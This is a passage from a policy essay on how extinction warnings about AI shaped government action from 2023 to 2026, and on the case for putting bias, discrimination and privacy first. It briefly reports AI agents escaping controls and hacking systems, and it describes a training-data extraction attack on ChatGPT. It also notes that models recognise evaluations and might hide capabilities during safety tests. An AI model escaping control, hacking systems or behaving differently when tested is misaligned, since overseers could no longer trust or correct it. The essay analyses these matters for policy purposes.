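Congress also considered a fairly wide range of AI issues. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI. One dealt with doomsday scenarios, and others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. In 2024 his working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Congress passed no general AI law. The best-known federal statute on an AI harm from these years, the Take It Down Act of May 2025,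 deals with a present harm. It criminalized publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes.

### Bletchley Park

The summit that Sunak had announced took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and it fits the distraction charge better than anything else governments did that year. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with extreme dangers: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. The fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality together.

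Before the summit, more than 100 civil society organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, wrote to Sunak. They said the summit marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that its organisers were too interested in remote existential risks. As examples of present harm, they cited people losing their jobs because of an algorithm and lenders profiling people unfairly.

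The organisers had explained in advance that they thought "existing international processes" and each country's own institutions could best deal with bias and misinformation, and that they did not mean to play these problems down. This is a sensible way to divide the work, much as climate summits leave local pollution to others.

But the division works only if somebody does the domestic half. In March 2023 Sunak's government had published a plan that left AI to existing regulators and created no new legal duties. A critic could fairly say that ministers had left present harms to a process they were not strengthening. They made that choice two months before the statement, though, and mainly to encourage innovation, so fear of extinction can't have been the cause.

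The 28 countries that signed the summit's declaration, including the United States and China, acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm and the need to address bias and privacy. The declaration did not require them to act on either. The summit's lasting result was the UK's AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce that Sunak had funded in April.

### What lasted

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That ended both the frontier reporting duties and the instructions on discrimination. The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, saying it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI. The second complaint fits the civil rights provisions better than the safety tests. In April 2025 Trump also told agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking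 rule or algorithm disadvantages one group. His hostility to that part of civil rights law extends well beyond AI, so extinction messaging is a poor explanation for these decisions.

Three weeks after the revocation, France hosted the next big summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the delegates that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Fear of extinction had dominated the Bletchley summit fifteen months earlier, but by the Paris summit competition had reduced extreme risk to a minor part of the programme.

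A few days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said that it would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. This is the clearest case of a government setting bias aside in favour of extreme dangers. Warnings about extinction may have contributed, because people worried about extreme risks had shaped the institute from the start. But the timing, so soon after Vance's speech, suggests that ministers also wanted to please Washington, where both "safety" and "bias" had become unpopular words. Other British bodies, such as the data protection and equality regulators, kept their powers over discrimination, so the main effect was that research on bias lost a well-funded team.

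The EU's timetable looks even more like crowding out, because the EU kept to its schedule for the most speculative dangers but delayed the rules that protect people from biased software. Under the AI Act, providers of the largest general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control, and the Commission's power to enforce those duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, credit and policing, were due to apply the same day, but a week earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028.

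Lobbying and unfinished technical standards explain the delay better than concern about extinction does. The Commission said the standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives had asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of European banks, employers and manufacturers, while the rules on the largest models affect a handful of mostly American companies, so the companies facing the high-risk rules had more allies in Brussels. The two sets of rules also don't divide neatly into future and present risks, because providers of general-purpose models have duties on copyright as well. Along with the delay, European legislators approved a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

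Extinction warnings probably had more influence on whether the systemic-risk rules existed at all. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on systemic risk, and legislators were still arguing over the proposal when the statement came out. But on 11 May 2023, before the statement, a European Parliament committee approved duties for developers of large models, largely in response to ChatGPT.

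In the United States, binding rules on catastrophic risk came from the states. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A narrower successor, SB 53, became law in 2025, more than two years after the 2023 statement. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. This is the clearest link between the statement and binding law, because the organisation that published the statement helped to write the first bill. New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. In June 2026, Amodei recalled Anthropic's support for all three laws and wrote that the time had come for stricter rules.

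### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a second test. In his post of 8 September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had worked at the company for four months and gave up his equity to leave. Two researchers still at Anthropic supported him. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years. Evan Hubinger put the chance above 10% within a decade, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026).

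By 11 September dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require developers to build a "kill switch" into AI systems so that a person could shut them down. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, a temporary panel of members from both parties. Moran asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

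The people who controlled the timetable did very little. With four working days left before a six-week recess, the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, planned a vote only on a narrow bill about data centres. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said on television that lawmakers must act urgently (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026), but he had not decided whether to back a select committee. Days later, 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on safeguards (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026). At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

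One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The lawmaker still wanted a select committee, because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to learn a lot about AI when a panel could do it for them. Warnings can use up this kind of staff time. A specialist panel might leave other committees more time for privacy and consumer protection, or it might give them an excuse to ignore AI altogether.

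On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most drastic proposal, a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

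MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives a different date for the bill, 3 September, five days before Coxon's post. That date is probably wrong, because Solender quotes Sanders saying after the post that he would "soon" introduce the bill. MeriTalk also reports that Sanders's office said the bill was necessary because systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their controls or entered other people's computers without permission.

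At the end of the month, Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord under which internal and external auditors would assess AI safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

### From the election to December

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) interpret this result as a mandate to act on AI. The new majority takes over in January 2027.

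On 24 November, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly doubted whether their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year. Mills (2026) wrote in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that the political debate was expanding from AI's economic effects to whether companies should build systems they may not be able to control.

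On 30 November Amodei published his own outline for a law. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that companies should slow down enough to build AI safely. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wanted from legislators:

- companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents;
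- government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block its release or internal use;
- independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee;
- a speed limit would keep AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a new model can help to build its successors;
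- the government would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

None of the five principles is about discrimination or privacy, but two other points in the essay matter for present harms. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) explains that Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he also wanted companies to remain liable for the damage they cause even when they follow the new rules. People harmed by an AI system could therefore still sue.

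At the same time, Amodei announced that Anthropic would voluntarily postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on better ones. For the law, he suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares, which had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, still rose 15.9% that day.

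Politicians were less impressed with Amodei's proposals. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), in the conservative National Review, said they had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. On the left, Casar replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Two days later Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He said it could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence, and that even if it didn't, it endangered jobs, privacy, children's well-being and democracy. "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts," he told colleagues, according to Hindustan Times. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, recent trouble with banking and air travel, and an OpenAI agent that had hacked Australia's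 healthcare system.

Sanders treated extinction risk and present harms as parts of one case against the AI companies, which is how the two concerns are supposed to help each other. The remedies he asked for were less balanced, since a pause on advanced AI, a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centres would do little for a patient whose records a company has already sold.

The table shows where the main proposals in Congress stood in early December 2026.

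| Proposal | Sponsors | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | Lieu and Moran | Some lawmakers still wanted one for certain companies (AP) |
| Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | Sanders and Casar | Sanders planned to reintroduce the bill in January (Hindustan Times reports his call for such a law) |
| House select committee | Lieu, in private | Jeffries had not ruled it out in October; some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it (Lau and colleagues) |
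| Senate select or joint committee | Gallego, John Hickenlooper, Chris Van Hollen | Undecided; Van Hollen lost the leadership election to Schumer, who had not taken a position (Lau and colleagues) |
| FRONTIER Act, with incident reporting and audits | Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte | Trahan was rewriting it; Obernolte, a Republican, had not agreed to the changes (Lau and colleagues) |

House members also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen joined. A caucus can help write bills and respond to incidents, but it cannot pass laws. By 4 December, nearly three months after Coxon's post, Congress had enacted none of these proposals, and AP found no clear consensus on which ideas would survive.

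### Warnings, hacks and votes

Coxon's warning, the summer's hacks and the election came within four months of one another, but the hacks gave legislators most of their reasons for acting. A kill switch and compulsory incident reports are natural responses to a system that has broken out of a test, and people can support them without believing that AI could cause extinction. Sanders's office justified even a ban on superintelligence mainly by pointing to the hacks.

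OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the rush of demands in Congress came only after 8 September. The summer recess may explain part of that gap. Still, the response came within three days, so the warning from Coxon and his colleagues was the likely trigger. It affected the number of politicians who spoke about AI, and when they spoke, more than what they proposed. Amodei had already asked in June for an agency modelled on the one that certifies aircraft.

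The election gave Democrats a majority and the power to schedule votes. Voters' wishes on AI are much harder to determine, because NBC's question combined AI with data centres, and a person angry about electricity bills could give the same answer as someone afraid of extinction. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected Trump's administration to veto anything Congress enacted. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need the support of dozens of Republicans.

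By December, the hearings in Congress of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had also added to the sense of urgency, AP reported. If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, it will be hard to say how much of it is due to Coxon.

The Democrats' plans still addressed present harms. Their November proposals combined independent testing of advanced systems with consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, saw some hope for a national privacy law, which earlier Congresses had failed to pass.

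*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists planned inquiries into government surveillance and children's data. On 30 November, Casar told Amodei that laws are better than blog posts, and he also led a letter from 37 House Democrats asking for an investigation of Google over antitrust and child privacy. At least one of the loudest supporters of a superintelligence ban was evidently able to work on privacy as well as the ban.

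The list of leading ideas that AP compiled on 4 December consists of federal safety standards, independent evaluation of frontier models, incident reporting, transparency rules for high-risk models and a kill switch, which some lawmakers favor. Privacy and discrimination are not on it. The omission may reflect the recent hacks, which were a failure of control, but it is also what critics of extinction warnings would expect if Congress has time for only one AI bill.

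For people with a complaint about biased software, the most important part of such a bill may be the clause on whether federal rules override state ones, which lawmakers had not agreed on. In the version Trahan was drafting, federal law would displace only weaker state rules. If Congress instead won industry support for a law on catastrophic risk by cancelling stronger state protections against discrimination, an extinction warning would have helped take away a legal right, even if newspapers kept writing about bias.

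## The case for putting bias, discrimination and privacy first

A government can put bias, discrimination and privacy first without believing that extinction warnings distract anyone. The case for doing so concerns the harms themselves, and it has four premises:

- AI systems already cause these harms, and researchers have documented them;
- the victims are identifiable people, often already disadvantaged, who have a claim to help now;
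- remedies exist, and outsiders can check whether they work;
- the institutions a country builds to deal with these harms will also help it to deal with larger ones.

Critics of extinction warnings have argued for putting bias, discrimination and privacy first. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Frederike Kaltheuner edited *Fake AI* (2021), a collection of essays about products that can't do what their sellers promise.

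Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, told Fast Company in May 2023 that AI does the most harm to groups such as Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs. In *Unmasking AI* (2023), Joy Buolamwini argues that AI systems already hurting people are more dangerous than hypothetical sentient ones because they are real. She calls the people these systems harm the "excoded".

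Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who has worked with Buolamwini, studies audits, in which outsiders test a product and publish the results. She and Roel Dobbe argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that safety researchers should learn from the failures of systems in use. Gebru's institute wants rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. It said in a statement quoted by Popular Science that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations".

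If all four premises are true, governments should act on these harms, but the case for putting them first also depends on how they compare with other dangers. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, told TechTarget in 2023 that worrying too much about extinction was like building fallout shelters while people go hungry. The analogy works only if war is unlikely, because a country that expected an attack next year would build the shelters.

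Ryan Calo, a law professor at the same university, thought companies needed outside pressure to address these harms. In a 2023 essay for Undark, he wrote that fixing them takes staff and money, which displeases shareholders. He predicted that action on extinction risk would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. That prediction now looks wrong, because by late 2026 Anthropic had delayed training its next model and its chief executive was asking Congress to let the government block dangerous models.

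### How software discriminates without instructions

Most of the systems in dispute learn from past cases, and hardly anyone programs a computer explicitly to reject women. Developers collect examples, choose what the system will predict, and let it find patterns. An employer, hospital or police force then decides how to treat people based on their scores.

The examples used to train an AI system may be skewed. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon had trained the tool on ten years of applications, most of them from men.

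Developers may also choose the wrong thing to predict, often because they have data on it. A police force wants to know where crime will happen, but its records show only the crime that people reported or officers found. Officers find more crime where they patrol more, so a system trained on those records may send them back to the same streets.

Deleting race or sex from the data doesn't prevent discrimination, because other facts can stand in for them. An address may indicate someone's race, and a gap in employment may reveal an illness. In June 2026, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit over AI hiring, refused to dismiss a claim about proxies such as employment gaps, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

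A system can also make more mistakes about one group than another, even when its scores mean the same thing for both. Suppose that a benefits office uses software to look for fraud among 1,000 claimants in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claimants | 200 | 100 |
| Honest claimants | 800 | 900 |
| Fraudulent claimants flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 160 | 80 |
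| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 20% | 8.9% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the software catches 80% of the fraud in each. Yet an honest person in Group A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. The general relationship is:

share of honest people flagged = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) / *r* × *c*

Here *p* is the proportion of the group committing fraud, *r* is the proportion of flags that are correct, and *c* is the proportion of fraud caught. If *p* differs between the groups while *r* and *c* are the same, the share of honest people flagged must also differ, unless every flag is correct. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. So two people can agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it is biased, because they care about different kinds of equality.

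### A health-care algorithm that confused cost with need

The best-known example with full data is now old, as it concerns patients treated between 2013 and 2015. American hospitals use software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

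Companies usually keep such software secret, so outsiders have to guess why it behaves as it does. Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, its scores and the later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

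The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, on the assumption that sicker people need more expensive care. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to possible reasons such as transport, childcare, mistrust of doctors and doctors' prejudice. For example, if the cut-off were a predicted cost of $10,000 and a White patient with four chronic illnesses were predicted to cost $10,500, a Black patient with the same number would be predicted to cost about $8,700. She would not qualify until she became ill enough to cost another $1,300.

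The hospital's data showed the same pattern. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. A fair score for this purpose would have satisfied

E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, White],

meaning that patients with the same score *R* have the same average health *H*, whatever their race. The software satisfied a similar equation for cost, more or less. It could not satisfy both while equally sick patients cost different amounts.

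People often quote the paper's estimate that removing the bias would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation behind that figure swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black ones until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill, which nobody could do in advance. With new software trained to predict chronic illness, Black patients made up 26.7% of the highest-risk group, compared with 14.1% for software trained to predict cost. A hospital that changed its software in this way could therefore have expected the Black share to roughly double.

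Doctors corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then used existing data to test a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction. The researchers hoped that the change would reach a later version of the product, but the paper does not report whether patients got better care.

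### Hiring

Much of the recent research on hiring concerns large language models, which can read a résumé and recommend whom to interview. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, recommended candidates with White-sounding names for a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found a smaller gap of 1.6 points.

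None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Seven clearly favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3 points, and most favoured women. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal, although they had only one model from 2023. They also point out that favouring Black candidates because of their names is still discrimination.

A second large audit found less bias in either direction. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. Listing a candidate first had about as much effect as any demographic difference they measured.

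Their results also cast doubt on simple bias tests. When the models saw the same application under four different names, they always ranked the four equally. When asked an open question about the request's purpose, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so they may have ranked the four equally only because the applications were otherwise identical.

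*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports contrary results. Its six models, which anyone can download, scored women lower when a job advertisement used "agentic" language, meaning words associated with assertiveness and ambition. Subtly exclusionary wording lowered the scores of candidates who weren't White. The main cause was a label stating the candidate's group outright, a much stronger signal than a name. Models may therefore have learned to ignore names while still scoring candidates differently by race or sex.

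A 2025 University of Washington experiment suggests that having a person make the final decision, as companies often say they do, is weak protection against biased AI. The 528 participants chose job candidates with help from a simulated AI, and when its recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90% of the time.

These experiments did not test products that employers were using, but *Mobley v. Workday* might. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said employers using its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours.

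The judge, Rita Lin, rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency. But she accepted that it could count as an "agent" of employers who had given it their job of rejecting or advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In May 2025 she let people aged 40 and over join a collective claim for age discrimination, under a legal test that Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described as a "low bar". Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people had joined by October 2026.

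In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes that could include millions of applicants. According to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs' experts calculated that the rejection rate for Black applicants was more than 18 standard deviations from what they would expect without discrimination, and the rate for women more than 15. Many rejections also arrived at night or at weekends, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that no human had read the application.

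A gap of eighteen standard deviations rules out chance, but that figure doesn't measure how large the gap is in percentage points. If a million people in each of two groups applied and employers rejected about 90% of them, a gap of less than one percentage point would be eighteen standard deviations. The figure also doesn't show the cause, which could be the software, the recruiters or differences between applicants.

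Workday made a similar point on 10 November, when it asked Lin to refuse the new classes and break up the age group. As Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports, it argued that:

- the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age and gave no opinion on causation;
- there was no evidence that its AI had scored most of the 15,000 people who joined;
- plaintiffs described the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

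The last argument would be strong if the two sets of employers were comparable, but it rests on one side's reading of the plaintiffs' own statements. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates. Neither he nor the public can examine how it works, so the lack of documented harm in hiring is poor evidence that no harm has occurred.

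### Lending and policing

Government agencies can demand records that job applicants can't get. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. She alleged that its underwriting model considered the average default rate at the college an applicant had attended, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. A loan applicant with a good financial record could lose points because other students from the same college had defaulted.

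In December 2025 the British government published tests of the face-recognition software that police use to search a national database of custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory had measured how often the software suggested a match when the person wasn't in the database. At one setting this happened in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The figure for Black women was 9.9%.

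Police chiefs had already reduced the bias by raising the score that a photograph needed to count as a possible match. But the Guardian reported that they reversed the change after police forces complained about losing leads, because the proportion of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The harm was measurable and the police knew how to reduce it, but they decided that keeping the leads mattered more. The government said it had bought a new algorithm that showed no significant bias in independent tests.

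### Privacy

Privacy harms can begin before a system makes any decision about a person. Whittaker has argued that today's AI depends on the surveillance business, because it needs the huge stores of personal data that technology companies collected to sell advertising.

The harm starts with the collection of training data. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Rachel Hong and her colleagues examined about 0.1% of CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images and captions for training AI. They found passports, credit cards and more than 800 job application documents belonging to real people. They estimated that the whole collection held hundreds of millions of images with faces or other identifying details. Most people in such a collection can't know they are in it.

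Collecting data this way is sometimes legal. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on its adult users' public posts, even though Europe has some of the world's strictest privacy laws.

Models can also repeat training data they have memorised. In 2023, Milad Nasr and his colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to produce passages from its training data instead, and about 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers. OpenAI blocked that particular trick. The researchers had spent only $200, so an attacker willing to spend more could have extracted far more.

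A model can work out private facts about a person without having memorised anything about them. In 2023 Robin Staab and his colleagues gave GPT-4 comments by real Reddit users and asked it to infer details such as their location, age and income. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. In February 2026 Simon Lermen and his colleagues used language models to match pseudonymous accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. They identified up to 68% of the users, with nine out of ten matches correct, while older methods identified almost none.

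These demonstrations show what someone could do, but nobody has counted the victims. Still, a single correct match could be enough to harm a whistleblower or someone hiding from a violent partner.

Face recognition has already harmed identifiable people. Police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in 2020 after software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter. In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight Americans wrongfully arrested after a false match. In several cases, officers had skipped basic checks such as looking for an alibi. Clearview AI built a database of more than 30 billion photographs from the internet to sell searches to the police and other agencies. The Dutch privacy regulator fined the company €30.5 million in 2024 for building the database without people's consent.

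### What remedies have achieved

Publicity seems to have led some companies to reduce bias in their products. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* tests after the companies named in the first audit had released new versions of their programs. Those companies' error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. The comparison group was not randomly chosen, but the difference suggests that public embarrassment helped.

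Doctors in the United States used to estimate kidney function with a formula that gave Black patients a higher result, so they seemed healthier than they were. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* cites the resulting delays in transplant referrals. The national transplant network banned race-based formulas in 2022 and then told hospitals to credit Black patients for the waiting time they had lost. By early 2024, more than 14,000 people had moved up the waiting list by an average of about two years, and more than 2,800 of them had received a kidney.

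The kidney formula is a short equation rather than AI in the modern sense, so it was easy to inspect and replace. It used race when it shouldn't have. The other medical example discriminated without using race, so banning race from software would have fixed only the kidney formula.

New York City's law on hiring software has achieved less. Since July 2023, employers have had to commission an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools, publish a summary and notify applicants. When researchers checked 391 employers a few months later, they found 18 audits. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to their software, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. The maximum penalty is $1,500 a day for each violation, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

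In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Amsterdam took more care and still failed. The city built software to choose which welfare applications to investigate for fraud, consulted benefit claimants and tested the software for bias. An early version wrongly flagged too many migrants, so developers adjusted the training data. In a live trial it wrongly flagged too many Dutch citizens and women instead, and it performed no better than the city's caseworkers. Amsterdam abandoned it in 2023. The city's checks caught the problem, but nobody found a way to make the software fair.

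Even in medicine, researchers know more about adjusting algorithms than about how they affect patients. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* reviews 58 studies. Of these, 17 looked at how algorithms affected disparities, and the other 41 examined only ways to reduce bias or known disparities.

### Objections

#### The law already covers much of this

American law has banned discrimination in hiring since 1964, and Mobley is suing Workday under laws older than the company. Massachusetts didn't need an AI law to pursue Earnest. If a company's use of software breaks existing law, governments may need to hire more investigators rather than pass more laws.

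But old laws leave gaps. Workday has argued that the federal law against age discrimination lets job applicants sue over deliberate bias but not over disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have read the law that way, while the California district court hearing Mobley's case took the opposite view in 2017. An applicant's rights may therefore depend on where they sue.

People also have to know that software judged them before they can complain. There have been few lawsuits over AI hiring, and experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* think many applicants don't know employers use it. Federal help has also shrunk. In 2025, following President Trump's order on disparate impact, the agency that enforces employment discrimination law told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. Private lawyers can still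 bring these claims, as Mobley's do, but few people can afford to fight a software company for years.

Some states have begun to fill the gaps. According to Mills, a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

#### The harms are smaller

A lost job or a wrongful arrest is a smaller harm than the death of everyone, and Calo and Buolamwini don't deny this. Calo replies that the chance of extinction is low, while bias and surveillance are certain. They can also affect many people, since 200 million Americans a year are subject to tools like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The strength of Calo's argument depends on how low the chance of extinction is.

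#### Fixing bias doesn't prevent a catastrophe

Making hiring tools fair would not stop an AI system from escaping a laboratory. Someone who expects a system capable of escape within a few years therefore has a good reason to resist putting bias first, unless the work on bias also helps people control AI systems.

Some work on bias, discrimination and privacy should come first. The hospital software had a badly specified goal, which is one of the four ways Yoshua Bengio expects AI could come into conflict with people. Its designers were competent and had no wish to harm Black patients, and the standard accuracy checks looked fine. Finding the problem took outsiders who had access to the data and were free to publish. Rules that guarantee this access would also be useful for frontier models.

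Bias auditors and researchers who test for dangerous capabilities also share a technical problem. A model that can detect a bias test may be able to detect a safety test and behave better during it than it would in use. Methods for disguising one kind of test could help with the other.

The overlap is smaller for the agencies themselves. An investigator with ten years of discrimination cases behind her knows how to get records from a reluctant company and compare rejection rates, but she won't know how to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do, or how to stop a thousand copies of it from attacking a network. A discrimination agency can also usually act after the first victims complain and still compensate them and protect the next applicants, but that would be too late for an AI system that people can no longer control.

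## Misuse and weapons, which both sides claim

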